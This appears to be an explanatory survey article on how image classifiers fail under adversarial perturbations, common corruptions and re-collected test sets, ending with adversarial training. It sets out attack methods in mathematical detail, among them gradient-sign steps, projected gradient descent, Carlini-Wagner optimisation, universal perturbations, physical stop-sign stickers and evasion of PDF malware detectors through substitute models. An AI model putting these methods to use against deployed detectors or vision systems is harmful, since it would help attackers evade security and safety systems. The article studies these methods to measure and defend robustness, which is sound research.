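# How classifiers fail under tiny perturbations, common corruptions and replicated test sets

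## What a test score promises and three ways to check it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a photograph and returns a category such as "frog" or "truck", while a spam filter sorts email into spam and not spam. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple arithmetic and produce one score per category. The category with the highest score is the prediction, and top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose prediction matches the label given in the dataset.

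A network starts with arbitrary numerical settings, called weights, and a training program adjusts them using small batches of labelled examples. For each batch, the program computes a loss, a number that grows as the correct category's score falls behind the others, and shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss. After enough passes, a large network gets nearly every training example right. This is weak evidence that it can classify new examples, because a network with millions of weights can store the ones it was trained on. Researchers therefore keep some labelled data out of training and measure accuracy on that.

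People read a high score on held-out data as a forecast that the classifier will do about as well on new inputs. Researchers have tested this forecast by changing the inputs and measuring the errors. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for tiny changes to an input that make a network fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged test images with noise, blur and weather effects. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new images by following the benchmark's own procedure. A classifier could pass one of these checks and fail another, so it matters which one people mean by "robustness", a term often used for all three.

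### From a test score to new data

The usual reasoning, as Recht and colleagues set it out, starts from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, an imagined source that produces labelled examples $(x, y)$ with fixed probabilities. What anyone wants to know about a classifier $f$ is its population loss:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y]\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ is just the probability of an error on the next example. Nobody can compute it, since nobody has $\mathcal{D}$. What one can compute is the error on a finite test set $S$:

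$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y]$$

Accuracy is one minus this number. For a large test set, $L_S$ will be close to $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ if the test examples are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$ and nobody used them to choose $f$. Statisticians call such draws "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed, and i.i.d. test accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the same distribution as the training data.

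A test score can forecast future performance only if the future inputs also come from $\mathcal{D}$. If every photograph in a benchmark shows its subject in daylight, the score may accurately measure performance on daylight photographs, but it can't be used to draw conclusions about photographs taken at night. A mismatch like this between training and test conditions is called a distribution shift.

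The condition about choosing $f$ can fail even if no one trains on the test set. A researcher who trains a hundred variants of a network and keeps the one with the best test score has selected partly for general accuracy and partly for luck on those particular examples. Over years of published work on one benchmark, this luck could accumulate and make $L_S$ smaller than $L_{\mathcal{D}}$, which is called adaptive overfitting.

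### The three benchmarks

CIFAR-10, the small dataset, holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to Alex Krizhevsky, who made it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails gathered by typing nouns into search engines. Paid students removed thumbnails that did not show the object, and the researchers then verified the labels and removed near-duplicates. Recht and colleagues still counted about 800 test images, 8% of the test set, with a near-duplicate elsewhere in the data. Tiny Images has since been retracted because pictures taken from the web may contain sensitive information, according to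 the dataset archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI).

ImageNet is much larger. The full database has some 14 million images, but in this field the name nearly always means the subset used for a yearly competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. Since 2012 that subset has had 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image has one correct label, even when it shows several things.

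The organisers found candidate images by searching for synonyms of each class name in several languages on search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then read a definition of the class and voted on whether each image contained the object. The organisers kept an image if a convincing majority voted yes. The number of votes required varied by class, because people agree more readily about cats than about Burmese cats. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five labelling errors.

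ImageNet's organisers never released the test labels, so most papers report accuracy on the validation set and treat it as the test set. The split between training and validation images is also not strictly i.i.d. Recht and colleagues point out that the training images came from several search engines, while the validation images came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

*SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), tests reading. Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text, which gave 107,785 question-answer pairs. They disabled copying and pasting in the interface and urged the workers to use their own words. A system must pick out the span of words in the passage that answers the question, so the possible answers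 change with every passage. For the development and test questions, other workers supplied at least two further answers each. The researchers divided the articles at random, 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing, so that all questions about one article are in the same set.

SQuAD scores answers with two measures, which Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree completely with a reference answer. F1 measures word overlap, so it gives partial credit to nearly correct answers. If the reference answer is "gravity" and a system returns "falls under gravity", one of its three words is correct (precision 1/3) and it has found the whole reference answer (recall 1). Exact match is 0, while F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.5, or 50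 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

### Average damage and worst damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich write ordinary accuracy as $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$ and alter it in two ways. For corruption robustness they take a set $C$ of corruption functions, where one function $c$ might add fog and another might blur the picture, and compute

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

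The inner part of the formula is the classifier's accuracy on images altered by one corruption. The outer part averages that accuracy over all the corruptions, weighting each by approximately how often it occurs in the world. Nothing in $C$ depends on the classifier. A practical benchmark has to replace the real frequencies with a list of corruptions that someone chose, so its score always depends on that list.

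For adversarial robustness the average becomes a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

Here $\delta$ is a set of small numbers to add to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and $b$ is the perturbation budget, which papers usually write as $\varepsilon$. Read literally, this expression picks one $\delta$ and adds it to every image. The more common quantity, robust accuracy, lets the change differ from image to image:

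$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\big)$$

Robust accuracy is a harder standard than accuracy under a single shared change, because it allows a different change for each image. In a test set of two images, one change might fool the classifier only on the first image and another only on the second, while no other change within the budget does any harm. Accuracy under any shared change would then never fall below 50%, but robust accuracy would be zero because each image can receive the change that fools the classifier.

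A classifier's average accuracy over the allowed changes can be much higher than its accuracy under the worst ones. If one in a million of the allowed changes to each image causes an error, the classifier would look perfect when tested on random changes, but its robust accuracy would be zero. Experimenters can't try every possible $\delta$, so they report accuracy under the worst change their search found, and a weak search overstates robust accuracy.

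Whether a change counts as small depends on the subscript $p$. The two most common choices are $p=\infty$ and $p=2$, and an image of three pixels, each a single grey value from 0 to 255, shows how they differ. Suppose the original is (100, 150, 200) and the altered version is (103, 146, 200), so $\delta = (3, -4, 0)$. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the biggest change to any one value, which is 4 here. The $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{3^2+4^2+0^2}=5$.

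Adding 4 to every pixel of the same image gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 4 and an $\ell_2$ distance of $\sqrt{48}$, about 6.9. Adding 5 to a single pixel gives 5 on both measures. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 therefore permits the first change but not the second, while an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 permits the second but not the first. In general, an $\ell_\infty$ budget allows a small change to every pixel, whereas an $\ell_2$ budget allows a larger change to a few pixels or a much smaller one to all of them.

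The gap between the two scales also widens as images grow. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a single grey level is an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 1 and an $\ell_2$ distance of about 55. Readers therefore need to know the measure, the image size and the units to interpret a budget. The units matter because many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which turns 8 grey levels into 8/255.

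### A fresh sample, and how much luck can explain

The replication check adds nothing to the images. Recht and colleagues collect a new test set $S'$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ that they control to resemble $\mathcal{D}$ as closely as they can, and compare the error on $S'$ with the error on $S$. They write $\mathcal{D}'$ and not $\mathcal{D}$ because repeating a procedure years later, with other workers, cannot guarantee the same distribution. The difference between the two errors splits into three terms:

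$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S-L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

The adaptivity gap is how much years of choosing models on the old test set have inflated their scores on it. The distribution gap is the change in score caused by systematic differences between the old source of examples and the new one. The generalization gap is only random sampling error in the new set, because no existing model was trained or chosen using it.

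Luck is the easiest of these to quantify. Each test image is a trial that the classifier passes or fails, so for a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ independent images, a 95% interval extends roughly $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ either side of the measured score. This is largest at $p=0.5$, where 10,000 images give 0.98 percentage points. Recht and colleagues use the exact Clopper-Pearson interval instead, and put the limit at one point either way, or two points for 99.99% confidence. More accurate classifiers have narrower intervals, about 0.6 points either way at 90% accuracy with 10,000 images. Their new CIFAR-10 test set has only 2,000 images, so its interval is wider, at about 1.2 points either way.

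Sampling error in both test sets affects the difference between a model's scores, but the effect is small. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and a new set of 10,000, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.55 percentage points, reached when accuracy is 50% on both sets. A drop of ten points would be about eighteen standard errors from zero, so it would need another cause, either adaptive overfitting or a real difference between the distributions. A single model's two scores are not enough to distinguish between these causes.

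This arithmetic assumes independent test examples, but SQuAD's are not fully independent. Its 9,533 test questions cover only 46 articles, and a system that struggles with one question about an article will probably struggle with others. Miller and colleagues report intervals averaging 0.6 F1 points either way on their new Wikipedia questions, but the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger. Dependence between examples is hardly a problem for the corruption and worst-case checks, because the experimenter scores the same images before and after the change, so an unlucky draw of images cannot produce the difference.

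| Check | What changes | Who chooses the change | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case within a budget | Pixel values, each by a small amount | A search against the model under test | Errors lie very close to ordinary inputs, and an opponent could find them |
| Average over corruptions | Image quality, through noise, blur, fog or compression | The benchmark's designer, without reference to the model | Ordinary damage lowers accuracy with no opponent involved |
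| New sample from a nearly identical distribution | The examples themselves, while the procedure stays as close as possible | Nobody on purpose; small differences creep in when people repeat the procedure | The old score depended on that particular test set, or on fine details of how people built it |

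## Searching for the smallest change that fools a classifier

If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can rise by one grey level, fall by one or stay the same, there are $3^{3072}$ possible images, too many to test. Researchers instead search for harmful changes using the gradient, which is also used to train the network. In training, the gradient measures how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The same calculation can hold the weights fixed and measure how the loss would change with each pixel value. Changing the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss then produces an image that the classifier handles worse.

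In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients this way to fool detectors of malicious PDF files, which face real attackers. Their detectors counted about 100 keywords in a file's internal structure. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can't easily remove them without corrupting the file, so the researchers only let the search raise the counts. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. At that setting, a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, missed almost every malicious file once the search had added 5 to 10 keywords. The attack worked nearly as well without access to the detector, when they used a substitute trained on 100 files that the detector had labelled.

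Neural networks seemed much harder to fool in the same tests, but Biggio and colleagues traced this to the search stalling after a few steps. The networks' output was almost flat across large regions, so the gradient there was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the search could continue and many more files were classified as harmless.

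### The closest image with a wrong label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the question to image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values and a chosen wrong label $l$, they wanted the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

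The last condition keeps the result a valid picture. The condition $f(x+r)=l$ is the awkward one, because the label stays the same until it suddenly flips, which gives an optimiser no hint about where to go. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The loss is computed for the wrong label $l$, so lowering it moves the image towards that class. The constant $c$ sets how heavily distance from the original image is penalised. If $c$ is too high, the image hardly changes and keeps its old label. If it is too low, the image gets the new label but changes more than necessary. The experimenters solved the problem for a series of values of $c$ to find the one that gives the closest image with label $l$. They used a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. L-BFGS is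 a standard optimiser that uses successive gradients to estimate how a function curves.

A neural network's loss has many local minima, so this procedure finds a close adversarial example, but perhaps not the closest. The distances it finds are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier.

Szegedy and colleagues found a small change that fooled the classifier for every image and network they tried. For AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1, so 0.0065 is about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. In the examples they printed, AlexNet classified every altered picture as an ostrich.

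Most of the measurements were on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Two networks with two hidden layers had test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%. The search reduced their accuracy on the training images to 0%, with average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, equivalent to $\ell_2$ distances of about 1.6 and 1.8. For a third network, built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input), the average distortion was 0.086.

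Larger random noise did much less harm, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the first two networks made no errors and the third misclassified 0.8% of the images. At a standard deviation of 1, where a person can hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%.

### Transfer to other models

An adversarial example might fool a network only because of an accident in that network's training. To check this, Szegedy and colleagues tested the images made for each model on the other models. In the table below, rows are the models they attacked, columns are the models they tested, and entries are error rates. The linear models have no hidden layers and differ in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

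| Images made for | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, strong | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-100 network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
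| 200-200 network | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Unaltered images | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

The other rows need to be compared with the bottom row. Images made for the 100-100 network give the strongly decayed linear model an error rate of 21.1%, but this isn't evidence of transfer, because the model gets 21.2% of unaltered images wrong. The same images raise the 200-200 network's error rate from 0% to 6.6%, which is a small amount of transfer. Images made for the 200-200 network give the 100-100 network an error rate of 20.3%, so how well examples transfer between two models depends on which model they were made for.

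Images made to fool the first linear model cause error rates of only 2% to 3.9% on the three networks with hidden layers. Images made for the linear model with medium weight decay cause error rates of 35.9% and 27.3% on the two ordinary networks, but their distortion is also larger, at 0.1. Random noise of that size causes no errors, so size alone does not explain these rates. Images made for the linear model with strong weight decay have the largest distortion and cause the highest error rates on the networks, up to 48.1%.

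All of these models had learned from the same digits, so Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other, then altered test images to fool them. All three networks misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images. Images altered to fool the first network raised the error rate to 26.2% on the second network, which was trained on the same half, but only to 5.9% on the third. Noise of similar size gave error rates of about 2.4%.

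Stretching each change to a distortion of 0.1, while keeping its direction, raised the error rates to 98% on the neighbour and 43% on the network with different training data. Noise of the same size left both rates below 3%. The smallest changes therefore transfer poorly, because they take an image only just over one model's boundary, and another model's boundary may be slightly further away. An attacker who has no access to a classifier can compensate with a larger change.

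### One step along the sign of the gradient

L-BFGS has to solve many optimisation problems for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss for the correct label $y$, $\theta$ denotes the weights, and $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. In a single step, every pixel changes by the maximum that the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows.

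Suppose a linear classifier for four-pixel images computes the score $s = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_4 - 1.2$ and predicts class A when $s$ is positive and class B otherwise. The image $(0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)$ belongs to class A, and its score is $1.2 - 0.4 + 1.5 - 0.6 - 1.2 = 0.5$, so the prediction is right. The loss for class A rises when the score falls. To lower the score, we decrease the pixels with positive weights and increase those with negative weights, so the signs of the pixel changes are $(-,+,-,+)$.

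With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the new image is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.4)$. Its score is $1.0 - 0.5 + 1.2 - 0.8 - 1.2 = -0.3$, so the prediction flips to class B. The score fell by 0.8, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights ($0.1 \times 8$). Any $\varepsilon$ above $0.5/8 = 0.0625$ would have flipped the prediction. Moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random would probably have failed, because only two of the sixteen combinations flip the prediction.

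For an $\ell_2$ budget, moving each pixel in proportion to its weight is better. The change $(-0.056,\ 0.028,\ -0.083,\ 0.056)$ reaches the boundary and has an $\ell_2$ length of 0.118. The sign step with $\varepsilon = 0.0625$ is slightly longer, at 0.125, but its largest change to any single pixel is smaller.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so no other change within the budget increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. On all ten digits, a maxout network, which is designed to behave almost linearly, misclassified 89.4% of the images after the same step. Its average confidence in its wrong predictions was 97.6%, so a low-confidence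 warning would have caught few of the errors.

A budget of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, a change anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it for MNIST because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a similar network had an error rate of 87.15% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but they had first rescaled the images so that the values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. That 0.1 is therefore not a tenth of the pixel range and can't be compared directly with budgets in grey levels. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the method's most famous example, an ImageNet picture that needed a far smaller change. Changing each value by 0.007, equal to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, turned a network's prediction from panda to gibbon. The example shows only one image and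 gives no success rate.

### Many small steps

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, and a direction that raised the loss at the start may lower it halfway through the step. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking short steps and computing the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

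$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step length, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the projection is simple clipping. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 grey levels and steps of 2. A pixel that starts at 100 and keeps rising would reach 110 after five steps, and the program sets it back to 108. Despite the word "descent", the search climbs the loss. It begins at a random point within the budget, and an experimenter can run it again from other points and keep the worst result.

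Such a search could easily end on a minor peak in the loss and miss a much higher one nearby. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final images lay far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no method relying on gradients alone will find significantly worse changes. They concede that an isolated higher peak could still exist, and 100,000 starting points are very few in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The experiment supports projected gradient descent as a sensible standard search but doesn't prove that it finds the worst case.

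An attacker doesn't need such a thorough search to fool an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues' undefended MNIST network classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a single gradient-sign step with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The choice of search matters more when someone claims that a network is robust. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Uri Shaham and colleagues that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, measured with the one-step method. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so the classifier can't tell them apart. The true robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$ must therefore have been far below 70%.

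### Carlini and Wagner's objective

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the original problem of finding the closest image with a chosen wrong label. The penalty method often did badly at this, and they traced much of the trouble to the loss. A classifier's last operation, the softmax, turns its raw scores (the logits) into probabilities that sum to one. When the right class has a probability very close to one, the probability of any other class is almost zero and barely changes with small changes in the image. Carlini and Wagner measured gradients of about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial one. A single constant $c$ cannot balance distance against loss in both places. If it is large enough to start the search, it is hundreds of thousands of times too large later on, and the search moves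 to the wrong label without keeping the change small.

Their alternative works on the logits $Z$ directly. For a target class $t$ they define

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The function $f$ measures the gap between the highest logit among the other classes and the target's logit. If the target's logit is 4 and the highest other logit is 9, then $f = 5$, and minimizing $f$ pushes the search to close the gap. With $\kappa = 0$, the function stops at zero once the target is ahead, and the search then only shrinks the change. A larger $\kappa$ makes the search continue until the target leads by that margin, which gives examples that are further from the original and that the network misclassifies with more confidence.

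To keep pixels between 0 and 1 they write the new image as $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and search over $w$. The function $\tanh$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, so any $w$ gives a valid image and the optimiser never runs into a wall. The whole problem is then

$$\text{minimise } \big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)-x\big\|_2^2 + c\cdot f\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\big)$$

Here $c$ multiplies the classification term, the reverse of Szegedy and colleagues' convention, so a small $c$ favours short distances. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest $c$ that still succeeds. In their comparison of objectives, they halved the interval for $c$ 20 times and took 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. They then round every pixel to a whole grey level, because an attack that needs fractional values fails once it is saved as an image file. If rounding undoes the attack, they adjust one pixel at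 a time until it works again.

They compared searches on 1,000 ImageNet images that Google's Inception v3 network had classified correctly. The table shows the mean $\ell_\infty$ change over successful attacks, converted to grey levels, and the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Search | Any wrong class | Randomly chosen class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 1 level, 100% | 16 levels, 2% | 0% |
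| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 1 level, 100% | 2.6 levels, 99% | 7.7 levels, 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1 level, 100% | 1.5 levels, 100% | 2.6 levels, 100% |

When any wrong label counts as success, the crudest method does as well as the best, and changing each value by about one grey level is enough. The methods differ when the experimenter wants a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner write that they can get any label they choose by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one grey level. Their own average changes for chosen labels, 1.5 and 2.6 levels, are also too small to notice, but they suggest that one level is enough for some images and labels, not for most.

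Under $\ell_2$, their method caused untargeted errors at a distance of 0.32, about a third of the 0.91 that the best earlier search needed. When each pixel could change by any amount, changing an average of 48 of the image's roughly 89,000 pixels was enough to cause some error. The older searches had failed on networks trained with defensive distillation because the gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The new searches succeeded on every image for these networks.

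### One change for every image

All of these searches start over for each new picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) looks for a single change that fools a classifier on most pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula describes this kind of shared change. One would expect it to fool the classifier much less often than a change tailored to each picture.

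Their algorithm starts with a perturbation $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training images one by one. For each image whose label $v$ doesn't already change, it finds the smallest addition that pushes the image across a boundary, adds it to $v$ and scales $v$ back to fit the budget. It repeats the pass until $v$ changes the labels of enough images. With 10,000 training images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10 grey levels, $v$ changed the predicted label on 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a $v$ computed from 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of the validation labels.

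These figures count changed labels rather than errors. They include images that went from one wrong label to another or from a wrong label to the right one, so accuracy fell by less than these percentages. All six networks date from 2015 or earlier, and the rates may not hold for later designs. One change shared by all images also has to be larger than one made for a particular image. Carlini and Wagner needed about one grey level to cause some error on Inception v3, whereas the universal change was allowed up to ten.

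Universal perturbations transfer between networks better than the smallest changes found by Szegedy and colleagues. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53.6% of labels on each of the five other networks. The lowest rate for any pair was 39.2%, when the perturbation computed for GoogLeNet was applied to VGG-16. An attacker could compute one perturbation on their own network and add it to any picture, without gradients from the target network or further computation.

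### Paper, stickers and cameras

A perturbation of a few grey levels might not survive being printed and photographed, since printing shifts colours and a camera adds blur and noise. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, describes the earliest test. They printed clean and altered images side by side on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone and cropped the photos automatically using printed QR codes. They used normal indoor light and held the camera roughly straight on, but did not control either carefully or try extreme angles. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reports that a large portion of the altered images still fooled the classifier, especially those made with one gradient-sign step. Repeated steps probably produce finer patterns that printing destroys more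 easily.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment eight years later, with a different outcome. It covers budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels and 113 photographs taken by hand with an iPhone 13 Pro. Printing destroyed the ordinary perturbations from both the one-step method and projected gradient descent, and the network classified those photographs correctly. The researchers then changed the search to compute its loss from predictions made after the print-and-photograph stage. Accuracy on the photographs dropped to zero in many settings, although the same images were weak attacks when fed to the network directly as files. The two studies used different printers and cameras, so neither gives a general success rate for printed images. The later result does show that an attack that fails when printed may succeed if the search accounts for printing.

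In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Ivan Evtimov and colleagues searched for a pattern of black and white stickers that would fool a classifier from many distances and angles, and put it on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of the images taken in the lab and 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle. The stickers are a large, visible change to a small area, and the sign counts as an adversarial example only because a person would still recognise it.

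Jiajun Lu and colleagues disputed how widely the road-sign attack applied. They had already argued that realistic changes of view defeat physical attacks, a claim that *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) contrasts with two later demonstrations, including the stop sign. They responded to the road-sign work in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), for which Evtimov and colleagues shared their data. A classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene, as a car's system would. The detectors that Lu and colleagues tested still recognised the altered signs. The two results are compatible, because Evtimov and colleagues designed their stickers to fool a classifier. Their attack did not transfer to these detectors, but the test did not show whether a search aimed at a detector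 would have worked.

### Whether real attackers matter

Some researchers doubt that such small changes pose a real danger. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few attackers have a reason to keep their changes imperceptible. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that people who evade deployed systems mostly rely on simple tricks and trial and error.

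This is probably right about crime, but it is a weaker objection to the measurements, because the search is a way to find the classifier's worst error within a budget and the result doesn't depend on who runs it. If a change of one grey level turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the classifier's high test score did not mean it would treat nearly identical pictures alike. The PDF experiment also shows that lacking access to the target is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, since a substitute trained on 100 labelled files was almost as useful as the detector itself.

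The objection has more force against anyone who uses robust accuracy as a forecast. Random noise exposed almost none of the errors in Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks, so a robust accuracy near zero doesn't show how often a classifier will fail when nobody is looking for its errors. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number, but admitted that they did not know how often such inputs occur. Against a determined opponent, the same score can underestimate failures because it counts only changes within the budget, which an opponent could exceed with a can of paint.

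## How well defended classifiers hold up

An ordinary network has almost no protection against these searches. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, includes one undefended CIFAR-10 network for comparison. That network classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0.00% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. Most defences that have survived re-testing use some form of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images.

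### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed change could produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker looks for the worst change $\delta$ to an image, which is the inner maximization, while the trainer looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under that change, which is the outer minimization. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no change within the budget can fool the network, whichever search the attacker uses.

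The four-pixel linear classifier from the previous section shows how ordinary and adversarial training differ. Its score for a class A image was $s = 0.5$, so the usual loss for a linear classifier, $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, is 0.47. Ordinary training reduces this loss. The worst change of 0.1 per pixel lowers the score to $-0.3$ and raises the loss to 0.85, which is the loss that adversarial training reduces.

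No formula gives the worst change to an image for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. For CIFAR-10, their program runs seven steps of this search on each training image, changing each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels in total. It then updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on the altered image with its original label. The program repeats the search each time an image comes up, because the network has changed since the last one. Each image needs seven gradients for the search and one for the weight update, so this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

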